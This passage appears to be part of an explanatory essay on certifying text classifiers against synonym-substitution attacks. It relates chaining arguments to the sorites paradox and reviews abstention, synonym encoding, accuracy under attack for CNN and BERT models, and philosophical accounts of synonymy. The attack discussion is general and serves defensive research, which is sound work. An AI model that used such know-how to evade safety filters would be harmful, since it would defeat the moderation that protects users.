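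Coding senses instead of words would stop this kind of drift, because each sense belongs to only one of WordNet's synonym groups. However, a program would have to infer the sense from the surrounding words, which the attacker may also change. In any table that includes near-synonyms, meaning can also drift gradually within a single sense. For example, "excellent", "good", "decent", "mediocre" and "poor" all rate quality, and each is close in meaning to the next.

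### Why a chain forces a constant label

Nothing in the problem depends on codes. Write x ~ y if either text is a permitted small change of the other, and suppose that a classifier f gives the same label to every such pair. For any chain x₀ ~ x₁ ~ … ~ xₙ, it follows that:

f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ)

The classifier therefore gives the same label to all texts that a chain connects. Chains of single-character edits connect every text to every other, since deleting and inserting characters one at a time can turn any text into any other. A classifier with a certified radius of at least one edit at every possible text would give every text the same label.

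If a classifier labels "an excellent film" positive and "a poor film" negative, and a chain of small changes connects them, then two adjacent texts in the chain must have different labels. Neither text can have a certificate that covers the other. Better training can change where in the chain this happens but cannot prevent it. The same is true of a human reader who has to label every review positive or negative.

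Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap", and usually credit it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step implies that a million grains don't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the argument requires a series whose neighbouring members differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last. The assumption that the word applies to both neighbours or to neither is called *tolerance*. A classifier that is robust at every text satisfies this assumption, because each of its labels applies to both neighbouring texts or to neither.

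Philosophers dispute whether "heap" has a sharp boundary, but a classifier that must output "positive" or "negative" definitely has one. Anyone can find it by running the classifier along the chain and seeing where the label changes.

The *epistemicist* account of vague words is especially similar to certification. It holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, someone can know that an object is blue only if objects of slightly different colours are also blue, so such knowledge is possible only in clear cases. Similarly, a verifier can certify a text only if its neighbours have the same label, so a text right beside the boundary cannot be certified even if its label is correct.

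### Certifying only chosen texts

Most published certificates avoid the problem by requiring robustness only around particular texts. Those of Jia and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues cover only direct synonyms of the original words, not synonyms of those synonyms.

Certified texts with different labels still have to be far enough apart that their certificates don't cover the same text. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is robust within a distance ε at two points and gives them different labels, the points are more than 2ε apart. The paper is about images, but a similar argument works for text. "The movie was good" and "the film was bad" are two word substitutions apart. If they had different labels and each had a certified radius of one substitution, both certificates would cover "the film was good", which would then need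 two labels.

This approach does not guarantee that the label will stay the same under further substitutions to a variant. A certificate for a review with "good" may cover the version with "decent", but then replacing "decent" with "mediocre" may change the label. A deployed filter may receive a text from the middle of such a chain.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Leino and colleagues instead add an extra output, ⊥, which means the classifier declines to choose a label. They call a classifier *globally robust* if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless at least one gets ⊥. The classifier therefore abstains in a band at least ε wide between any two labels.

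To decide when to abstain, they use limits on how fast each score can change. Let j be the label with the highest score, yⱼ, and let Kᵢ be the most that the score yᵢ can change per unit of distance. The score of ⊥ is the highest value, over all other labels i, of:

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

This accounts for the largest possible rise in the rival's score and fall in the winner's. If ε is 0.5, both K values are 1, and the rival scores 1.0, then ⊥ scores 2.0. The classifier keeps the winning label if its score is 3.0 but abstains if it is 1.8. This check certifies robustness within ε of each input the classifier answers. Using ε/2 in the formula is enough to guarantee global robustness at distance ε.

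The drawback is that the classifier labels fewer inputs. According to *Playing it Safe* (2019), a band around the boundary catches more attacked inputs, but also more ordinary ones. Leino and colleagues hope that mainly unusual inputs will fall inside the band. That seems more realistic for images of handwritten digits, where few real examples lie halfway between a 3 and an 8, than for reviews, where "a decent film" is an ordinary phrase.

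Abstention also creates a boundary between each label and ⊥. One small change can still turn "positive" into ⊥, so an attacker who cannot reverse an answer may be able to prevent one. A safety filter would have to block or review every text that gets ⊥, which means more false alarms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of vagueness that add a third category between true and false face a similar objection, because a sharp line between "true" and "unclear" is no easier to justify than one between "true" and "false".

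### Cutting the chain

Another option is to keep the codes but split the giant class. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. They give each word without a code the code of its nearest synonym that already has one. If no synonym has a code, the word becomes its own code. They then give the word's code to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

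The order in which the program takes the words can decide whether opposites get the same code. Suppose that in the list "good, decent, mediocre, bad" each word is a synonym only of the words next to it. If the program takes "good" and "bad" first, "decent" gets the code of "good" and "mediocre" gets the code of "bad". If it works from left to right, all four get the code of "good". Taking the most frequent words first helps here because "good" and "bad" are both common. In the experiments, a random order barely changed clean accuracy but made the classifiers much easier to attack.

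The table shows clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of three synonym attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Normal training | Interval bound training | Synonym codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7 / 4.4 | 78.6 / 71.5 | 86.8 / 66.4 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 / 24.5 | not tested | 89.5 / 89.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 68.4 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 61.0 | 65.8 / 49.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6 / 15.8 | 51.2 / 30.0 | 69.0 / 48.6 |

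The codes reduce clean accuracy only slightly and protect BERT almost completely against these attacks, but CNNs with interval bound training held up better under attack. Wang and colleagues don't certify any of their classifiers. In the four-word example, "decent" and "mediocre" are synonyms with different codes, so an attacker can still change the classifier's input by swapping them. A certificate would have to cover every combination of such swaps. The verifier for typos does this by listing the possible codes, but long reviews could have far too many combinations to list.

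Clustering can also merge words that a reader would keep apart. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News stories with arbitrary ones and found that a CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence that merging is harmless in sentiment classification, where one word can decide the label. In their tests on IMDB film reviews, accuracy under attack rose as they allowed synonyms to lie farther apart, up to a distance of 0.5, and then fell. They attribute the fall to drift in meaning.

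### Letting the score change gradually

The chaining argument depends on labels staying exactly the same. If each small change may have a small effect, the effects can add up along the chain. Suppose a classifier gives each review a score between 0 and 1 for how positive it is, and the score can change by at most K per unit of distance. LipsLev places this kind of limit on character edits. A chain of n one-unit steps can then change the score by up to nK, so the classifier can distinguish the two ends even though every step stays within the limit. The counterpart in philosophy is a degree theory, in which "this is a heap" becomes slightly truer with each added grain.

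Leino and colleagues prove that requiring a classifier's output to change gradually everywhere need not reduce the number of certified test inputs. If a finite set of points can be certified using a separate limit on the rate of change around each point, then there is a classifier that gives those points the same labels and certifies them using a single limit for all inputs. They caution that training may not find such a classifier.

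A longer chain lets the score change more gradually. With a million grains of wheat, each grain could change the score by a millionth. The WordNet chain from "good" to "bad" has only four links, so if a classifier scores the one-word review "good" at 0.9 and "bad" at 0.1, at least one of the four swaps must change the score by 0.2 or more. If distance is the number of word edits, "good" is one step from "bad", so the limit K must be at least 0.8. That limit would also let almost any harmless swap change the score by as much as 0.8.

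A gradual score suits tasks such as ranking reviews or deciding which messages a moderator should read first, where a small error has a small effect. But a website that deletes every post with a score above 0.5 has a sharp boundary again, and will keep a post that scores 0.49 while deleting a nearly identical one that scores 0.51.

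## Definitions of sameness of meaning and whether they can be checked

A certificate over meaning would need a perturbation set containing every text that means the same as x. That set would need an exact definition, a program that can decide whether a given text belongs to it, and a verifier that can cover all its members, either by listing them or by bounding them together. A set defined by edit distance meets all three requirements, but edit distance measures spelling rather than meaning.

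### The same truth conditions

By one definition, two sentences mean the same thing if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. "Anna sold Ben the car" and "Ben bought the car from Anna" meet this definition, but "the film was good" and "the film was bad" do not.

Carnap made the idea precise for artificial languages in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He calls a sentence L-true if its truth follows from the language's semantic rules, without any facts about the world. Two sentences are L-equivalent if the rules alone guarantee that they have the same truth value. In place of possible situations, he uses *state-descriptions*, each of which marks every simple statement as true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a sentence is necessary on his account if it holds in every state-description.

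Defining sameness of meaning as having the same truth conditions fails for necessary truths. "Seven is a prime number" and "no unmarried man is married" are both true in every situation, so the definition counts them as synonymous. But a classifier that sorts sentences into mathematics and family life should give them different labels.

State-descriptions also depend on someone supplying the synonyms. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) points out that they work only if the simple statements are independent of each other. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" can each be true or false separately, some state-description makes both true, and "no bachelor is married" no longer counts as a necessary truth. To exclude that state-description, whoever defines the language has to add that bachelors are unmarried.

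Definitions that compare when sentences are true also don't cover questions and requests, which are neither true nor false and make up much of what a safety filter receives. A definition for them would have to compare something else, such as the answers a question allows or the actions that would satisfy a request.

A program can decide L-equivalence by checking every state-description when the sentences combine simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". With 20 simple statements, there are 2²⁰ state-descriptions, or about a million. L-equivalence is much harder to decide for sentences with "all" and "some".

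### The same structure with synonymous parts

Carnap also defined a stricter relation, *intensional isomorphism*. *Mates and the hierarchy* (Rattan and Durand, 2022) explains that two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same structure and each part of one is L-equivalent to the corresponding part of the other. The sentences about seven and unmarried men do not meet this definition, because their parts differ. *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (Church, 1954) attributes to Carnap the criterion that two sentences express the same belief exactly when they are intensionally isomorphic.

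The stricter relation helps explain why someone can learn something from "all brothers are male siblings" but not from "all brothers are brothers", even though "brother" and "male sibling" apply to the same people in every possible situation. Carnap can reply that the two sentences differ in structure, since "male sibling" has two parts and "brother" has one.

Word-substitution certificates use a rough version of this relation. They keep the word order and replace each word with a near-synonym. If the synonym table were perfect, every text in S(x) would be intensionally isomorphic to x, but S(x) would still leave out most paraphrases, including the pair about Anna and Ben, whose structures differ.

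In 1950 Benson Mates argued that even perfectly matched synonyms can change whether a sentence is true. Rattan and Durand discuss his objection with an example from Hilary Putnam, which assumes that "Greek" and "Hellene" are synonyms:

- No one doubts that anyone who thinks all Greeks are Greeks thinks all Greeks are Greeks.
- No one doubts that anyone who thinks all Greeks are Greeks thinks all Greeks are Hellenes.

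The sentences have the same structure and synonymous parts. The first is true, but the second seems false because we can easily imagine someone doubting it, such as a person who thinks many people have never heard the word "Hellene". Mates held that the same argument works against any adequate account of synonymy. Putnam wrote that if we take this seriously, no two different terms are synonyms.

Rattan and Durand avoid that conclusion by allowing degrees of synonymy. They start from Gottlob Frege's view that a word inside a belief report refers to its own ordinary sense instead of to things in the world. To refer to that sense, the word has to express a further, higher-order sense. "Greek" and "Hellene" can then share their ordinary sense but differ at the next level, which matters only when one belief report is embedded in another. Words that agree at every level would be interchangeable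 everywhere. This account preserves ordinary synonymy but requires an unlimited series of senses, and Rattan and Durand leave open how anyone could learn a language that has one.

Film reviews seldom contain sentences like Putnam's, so his example matters little for sentiment classifiers. It matters more for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Ann doubts that all Greeks are Hellenes" does not obviously imply "Ann doubts that all Greeks are Greeks", although only one word has changed.

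A program could check intensional isomorphism quickly if given the structure of each sentence and a table of L-equivalent words. Quine's essay is about whether anyone can justify the entries in such a table.

### Swapping words without changing the truth

A definition that goes back to Leibniz, and does not refer to meanings, counts two expressions as synonymous if replacing one with the other never changes whether a sentence is true. Quine tests it on "bachelor" and "unmarried man". The substitution fails in the phrase "bachelor of arts" and in the sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", which becomes false. He is willing to set such cases aside by treating a quotation or a fixed phrase as a single word.

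His main objection is a dilemma about the language in which we make the swaps. If the language can describe which things have which properties but has no words like "necessarily", any two terms that apply to the same things are interchangeable. For example, if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can replace each other in every sentence without changing whether it is true, even though they differ in meaning.

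Adding "necessarily" to a sentence distinguishes synonyms from terms that merely apply to the same things. "Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace the second "heart" with "kidney". "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" stays true if we replace the second "bachelors" with "unmarried men". Quine objects that this test works only if "necessarily" produces a truth just when it is applied to an *analytic* statement, one that is true because of what its words mean. "No bachelor is married" is analytic because we can replace "bachelor" with its synonym and get a truth of logic. The test for synonymy therefore relies on a word that we can explain only through synonymy. Quine describes the argument as "not flatly circular, but something like it".

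Using dictionaries to explain synonymy is still circular. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that speakers already use the two alike, so the entry is evidence of synonymy but doesn't explain it. Quine makes an exception for abbreviations. If someone introduces a new symbol to stand for a longer phrase, the two are synonymous because that person defined the symbol that way.

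He also thinks artificial languages do not help. Their designers can write "semantical rules" that list which statements are analytic, but the rules do not explain what makes those statements analytic.

The interchangeability test is also hard to run. There are infinitely many sentences in which to try a swap, and in the language without "necessarily" the result depends on facts about the world. For example, a program would have to determine whether any creature has a heart but no kidney.

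### A concept without a strict definition

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) replies that Quine asks too much. He seems to want exact conditions for when two expressions are synonymous, stated without related notions such as "analytic" or "necessarily". Few concepts meet that standard. Nobody has defined "morally wrong" without using words like "blameworthy", but few people conclude that the phrase is meaningless.

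They also point out that people who use the word "analytic" largely agree about which statements it fits, in new cases as well as the ones they learned from. This agreement is hard to explain if the word marks no distinction. They further argue that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, two sentences are synonymous when every true answer for one is also true for the other. Someone who calls synonymy senseless would therefore have to give up the idea that sentences have meanings.

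Grice and Strawson explain a related notion, logical impossibility, without defining it, by comparing two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe it, but a good enough demonstration would convince us. If someone says the child is an adult, and insists they mean it literally, we no longer understand them. A learner can begin to learn the concept from this contrast between disbelief and incomprehension, without relying on the other terms in Quine's circle.

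Their defence of ordinary talk about meaning is persuasive, but it is little help in building a verifier. They accept that explanations of sameness of meaning do not give the necessary and sufficient conditions a program needs. They also report that people hesitate over roughly the same borderline cases, but a certificate has to place every text, including the borderline ones, either inside or outside the perturbation set.

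Grice and Strawson sketch one definition that looks more exact. Quine had argued that observations test a statement only together with other beliefs. So they suggest calling two statements synonymous if, given the same assumptions about other statements, every experience supports or undermines both to the same degree. Checking this would mean considering every possible experience under every set of assumptions. They offer the definition only to show that Quine's view of evidence leaves room for one, and do not defend it.

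Quine's exception for abbreviations, which are synonymous by stipulation, is more useful here. Grice and Strawson compare him to a man who understands how one thing can fit another only if somebody made it to fit. For certification, deliberately created sameness may be enough. A developer can stipulate that "film" and "movie" count as the same in one system, and a program can apply that decision exactly. Whether the decision matches readers' understanding is an empirical question.

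In *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, Carnap (1955) treats meaning as something linguists can investigate empirically and argues that the concept applies even to a robot.

### Likeness instead of sameness

In *On Likeness of Meaning*, Goodman (1949) held that different expressions can be alike in meaning but never identical, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* also reports. *A reconception of meaning* (1993) describes likeness as the degree to which two expressions can replace each other in the contexts that matter, and says that only an expression and itself reach the maximum. The paper accepts that likeness comes in degrees but rejects Goodman's proof that no two expressions are exactly alike. The proof avoids contexts that quote an expression, such as a statement about the letters in "bachelor", but the paper claims that it in effect allows them.

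A program could measure likeness of meaning as the share of true sentences that stay true when one word replaces another. Suppose a researcher collects 100 true sentences containing "film" and 96 stay true with "movie". The likeness is 0.96 for that collection. For sentences about photography, where "film" can mean the strip inside a camera, it might be 0.20. The measure is exact once someone chooses the sentences, but a certificate also needs a cut-off, and the idea of likeness doesn't determine whether it should be 0.90 or 0.99.

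Linguists also accept approximate sameness of meaning. In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Bhagat and Hovy observe that a strict logical definition requires full equivalence, whereas linguistics accepts a looser relation that is hard to define. They call the looser cases quasi-paraphrases and list 25 operations that produce them, such as replacing a word with a synonym or turning an active sentence into a passive one. Some operations rely on knowledge of the world, as when a reporter writes "the White House" for "the president". The list could help someone build a perturbation set, but each operation roughly preserves meaning only in suitable sentences. For example, "the White House" and "the president" may be interchangeable in a story about policy, but not in one about the building's leaking roof.

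Goodman's view of definitions suggests a more practical standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a geometrical point, which can be defined as either a certain class of straight lines or a certain set of shrinking concentric spheres. These are different objects, but either definition works because both stand in the relations that geometry needs. By the same standard, a replacement text would only have to preserve what the task requires.

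### Tests that programs and people can apply

Engineers need to decide whether each pair of texts has the same meaning, so they use tests that always give an answer. Each test defines an exact relation between texts, but measurements are needed to show whether that relation matches sameness of meaning.

Entailment in both directions is the closest to the philosophers' definitions. A program treats two texts as equivalent if a trained model judges that each follows from the other. Farquhar and colleagues used this test in 2024 to detect answers that a language model had made up. They sample several answers to one question, group those that entail each other, and compute the *semantic entropy* of the groups:

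−(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Here p is a group's share of the answers. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean "Paris", it is 0. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. An occasional wrong grouping does limited harm, because the method only has to estimate how scattered the answers are.

A certificate leaves less room for error in judging entailment. A perfect judge would again treat all necessary truths as having the same meaning, since two sentences entail each other exactly when they are true in the same situations. A trained entailment classifier follows the looser standard of the people who labelled its training data, and it can also be fooled by word substitutions. *Balanced Adversarial Training* found that synonym swaps can fool entailment classifiers on MNLI, so the swap being assessed could itself change the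 classifier's output.

Language models that judge paraphrases directly also make errors. In tests by Pinneri and Louizos, a lenient setting accepted many texts that were not paraphrases, and a strict one rejected most of those that were. A verifier that relied on such a judge would carry these errors into the set of texts it checks.

Embedding similarity takes less computation. Two texts count as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least some threshold, such as 0.9, which a program can always check exactly and almost instantly. But Chiang and Lee found that sentences that differ by an antonym can score as high as sentences that differ by a synonym, so no threshold separates them reliably. The relation is also not transitive, because two texts that each score 0.9 with a third can score as little as 2 × 0.9² − 1, or 0.62, with each other.

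Researchers still measure all these programs against human judgment, and a definition could refer to people directly by counting two texts as equivalent if most members of a panel say they are. But the panel's answers depend on who is on it and what they are asked. Even the two annotators who checked rewordings for Casadio and colleagues often disagreed about which ones were mislabelled.

Larger panels reduce this noise but do not eliminate it. If each annotator were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time, which would still leave about 27 wrong verdicts in a list of 1,000 variants. Real errors are rarely independent, because the same awkward sentences tend to confuse everyone. Panels also could not read every permitted variant of a typical film review.

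### The same right label

For a classifier, two texts can count as equivalent if they deserve the same label, even if their meanings differ. This is similar to Quine's remark that for most purposes it is enough if two terms apply to the same things. On this definition, "an enjoyable thriller" and "the movie was good" are equivalent for sentiment analysis, even though a thriller is only one kind of film. The relation is also transitive, because it divides the texts into one class per label.

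It does require someone to say what the right label is. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska introduce an idealized judge, the *oracle*, which correctly labels every text that fits a task and rejects every text that doesn't. An oracle for film reviews would label any text that expresses a judgement about a film, and would reject a recipe. An ordinary classifier makes mistakes and would have to give the recipe a label.

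They use the oracle to define which texts a *linguistic rule* may generate from an original. The rule may add, remove or replace words as long as the oracle accepts the results. This condition requires only that the new text still fit the task, so the label can change. For example, their negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "a bad film".

Their robustness condition is also weaker than a certificate because it only requires the classifier's average performance on the generated texts to be at least p − τ, where p measures how well the classifier performs on the task and τ is a small tolerance. With p at 0.90 and τ at 0.05, an average of 0.85 is enough, so a classifier can meet the condition while consistently failing on some of the texts.

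If S(x) contained every text to which the oracle assigns the same correct label as x, certifying one positive review would mean proving that the classifier labels every positive review positive. That would be perfect accuracy on the positive class rather than robustness around one text.

Checking membership in this set is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose a program E takes any two reviews and correctly reports whether they deserve the same label. Given one review a that is known to be positive, E can classify any new review x, because x is positive if its label matches that of a and negative otherwise. E and a single labelled example therefore make a perfect classifier, which could be used in place of the one being certified.

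A checker that only compares texts one word edit apart has the same problem. Suppose a program starts from "the movie was good", which is positive. When it changes "good" to "bad", the checker returns "different", so the program switches the label to negative. When it then changes "movie" to "film", the checker returns "same", so "the film was bad" is also negative. By repeating this, the program could classify any review that it can reach through texts with a clear sentiment, so a checker that is right about every such edit is also a perfect classifier for those reviews.

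Two practical exceptions remain. When a trusted judge is too slow or expensive to run on every message, it can help to test a faster classifier in advance. A checker can also be reliable for a small part of the language, where the perfect classifier it implies would also be easy to build.

### What logic can decide

One can also translate texts into a formal language, usually first-order logic, and have a program compare the formulas. First-order logic has symbols for properties and relations, along with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Two formulas are equivalent if they are true under the same interpretations of the property and relation symbols.

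No program can decide, for every pair of first-order formulas, whether the two are equivalent. In 1936 Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true under all interpretations. A formula is true under all interpretations exactly when it is equivalent to a trivially true one, such as "everything that is red is red", so a program that decided equivalence could also decide this, which is impossible.

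If two formulas are equivalent, a program can still confirm it by working through all proofs in order until it finds one that shows the equivalence. If they are not equivalent, the search may go on forever, so failing to find a proof after a week does not show that the formulas differ.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for formulas of every length, but this is less of an obstacle for short texts. There are finitely many film reviews below a fixed length, and automated provers settle many short formulas quickly. Translating the text into formulas is a bigger problem. "Every critic liked a film" can mean that they all liked the same film or that each liked some film, and the two readings have different formulas. A prover also treats "film" and "movie" as unrelated symbols until someone adds a rule connecting them, which again requires a synonym table.

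Equivalence is decidable in some restricted languages. Suppose a language has only two properties, "horror film" and "good", and no relations. There are four kinds of thing: good horror films, horror films that aren't good, good things that aren't horror films, and everything else. The truth of any sentence depends only on which of these kinds exist. If at least one thing exists, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases, and a program can check whether two sentences have the same truth value in all of them.

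"No horror film is good" and "nothing good is a horror film" are true in exactly the same cases, so they are equivalent. "All horror films are good" and "all good things are horror films" are not equivalent. If only bad horror films existed, the first sentence would be false and the second would be true, because nothing would be good.

The number of cases is 255 with three properties and about 4.3 billion with five, although better algorithms avoid checking each one. Adding a single relation, such as "liked", makes equivalence undecidable in general.

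### From deciding to certifying

Certification requires a way to generate the texts equivalent to the original, or a shape such as a box that contains them all. Even a perfect program for comparing two texts would not be enough, because there are far too many possible texts to compare each one with the original. The table separates the three questions for some of the relations above.

| Relation to the original text | Exact definition | Program can decide it | Verifier can cover the whole set |
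|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted swaps from a fixed synonym table | yes | yes | often, with interval bounds or smoothing |
| Similarity above a threshold | yes | yes | no known way to list the texts |
| Equivalence in first-order logic | yes | no | no, the list of equivalents never ends |
| Same right label | only through an ideal judge | only with a perfect classifier | no |
| Same fixed template | yes | yes | yes, by listing the texts |

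In first-order logic, a program can list every formula equivalent to a given one by working through all proofs, but no program can always determine whether a particular formula will appear on the list.

Templates are the clearest case in which all three answers are yes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska write sentences with open slots and fix the right label for each template in advance. One of their negative templates is "It is [false] that this [thriller] movie is [very] [good]". The alternatives are "wrong" and "incorrect" for the first slot, "horror" and "comedy" for the second, "extremely" and "incredibly" for the third, and "nice" and "fantastic" for the last. With three choices in each slot, the template produces 3⁴ = 81 sentences. A developer can run a classifier on all 81, and if it labels every one "negative", this proves that it is robust on the whole set. The proof needs no bounds and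 works for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text.

A label fixed in advance can still be wrong. Another template, "This [horror] movie is not [extremely] [bad]", has the label "positive", but a film can be poor without being extremely bad. Likewise, "It is false that this comedy movie is incredibly fantastic" could describe a film that is merely good. There are only 81 sentences, so a person can read them all and remove the mistakes.

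Larger generators lose that advantage. They may produce texts whose correct label differs from the original's, or miss paraphrases that an attacker could use. Nobody has a generator for unrestricted English that avoids both faults, or a test that could show that a generator avoids them.
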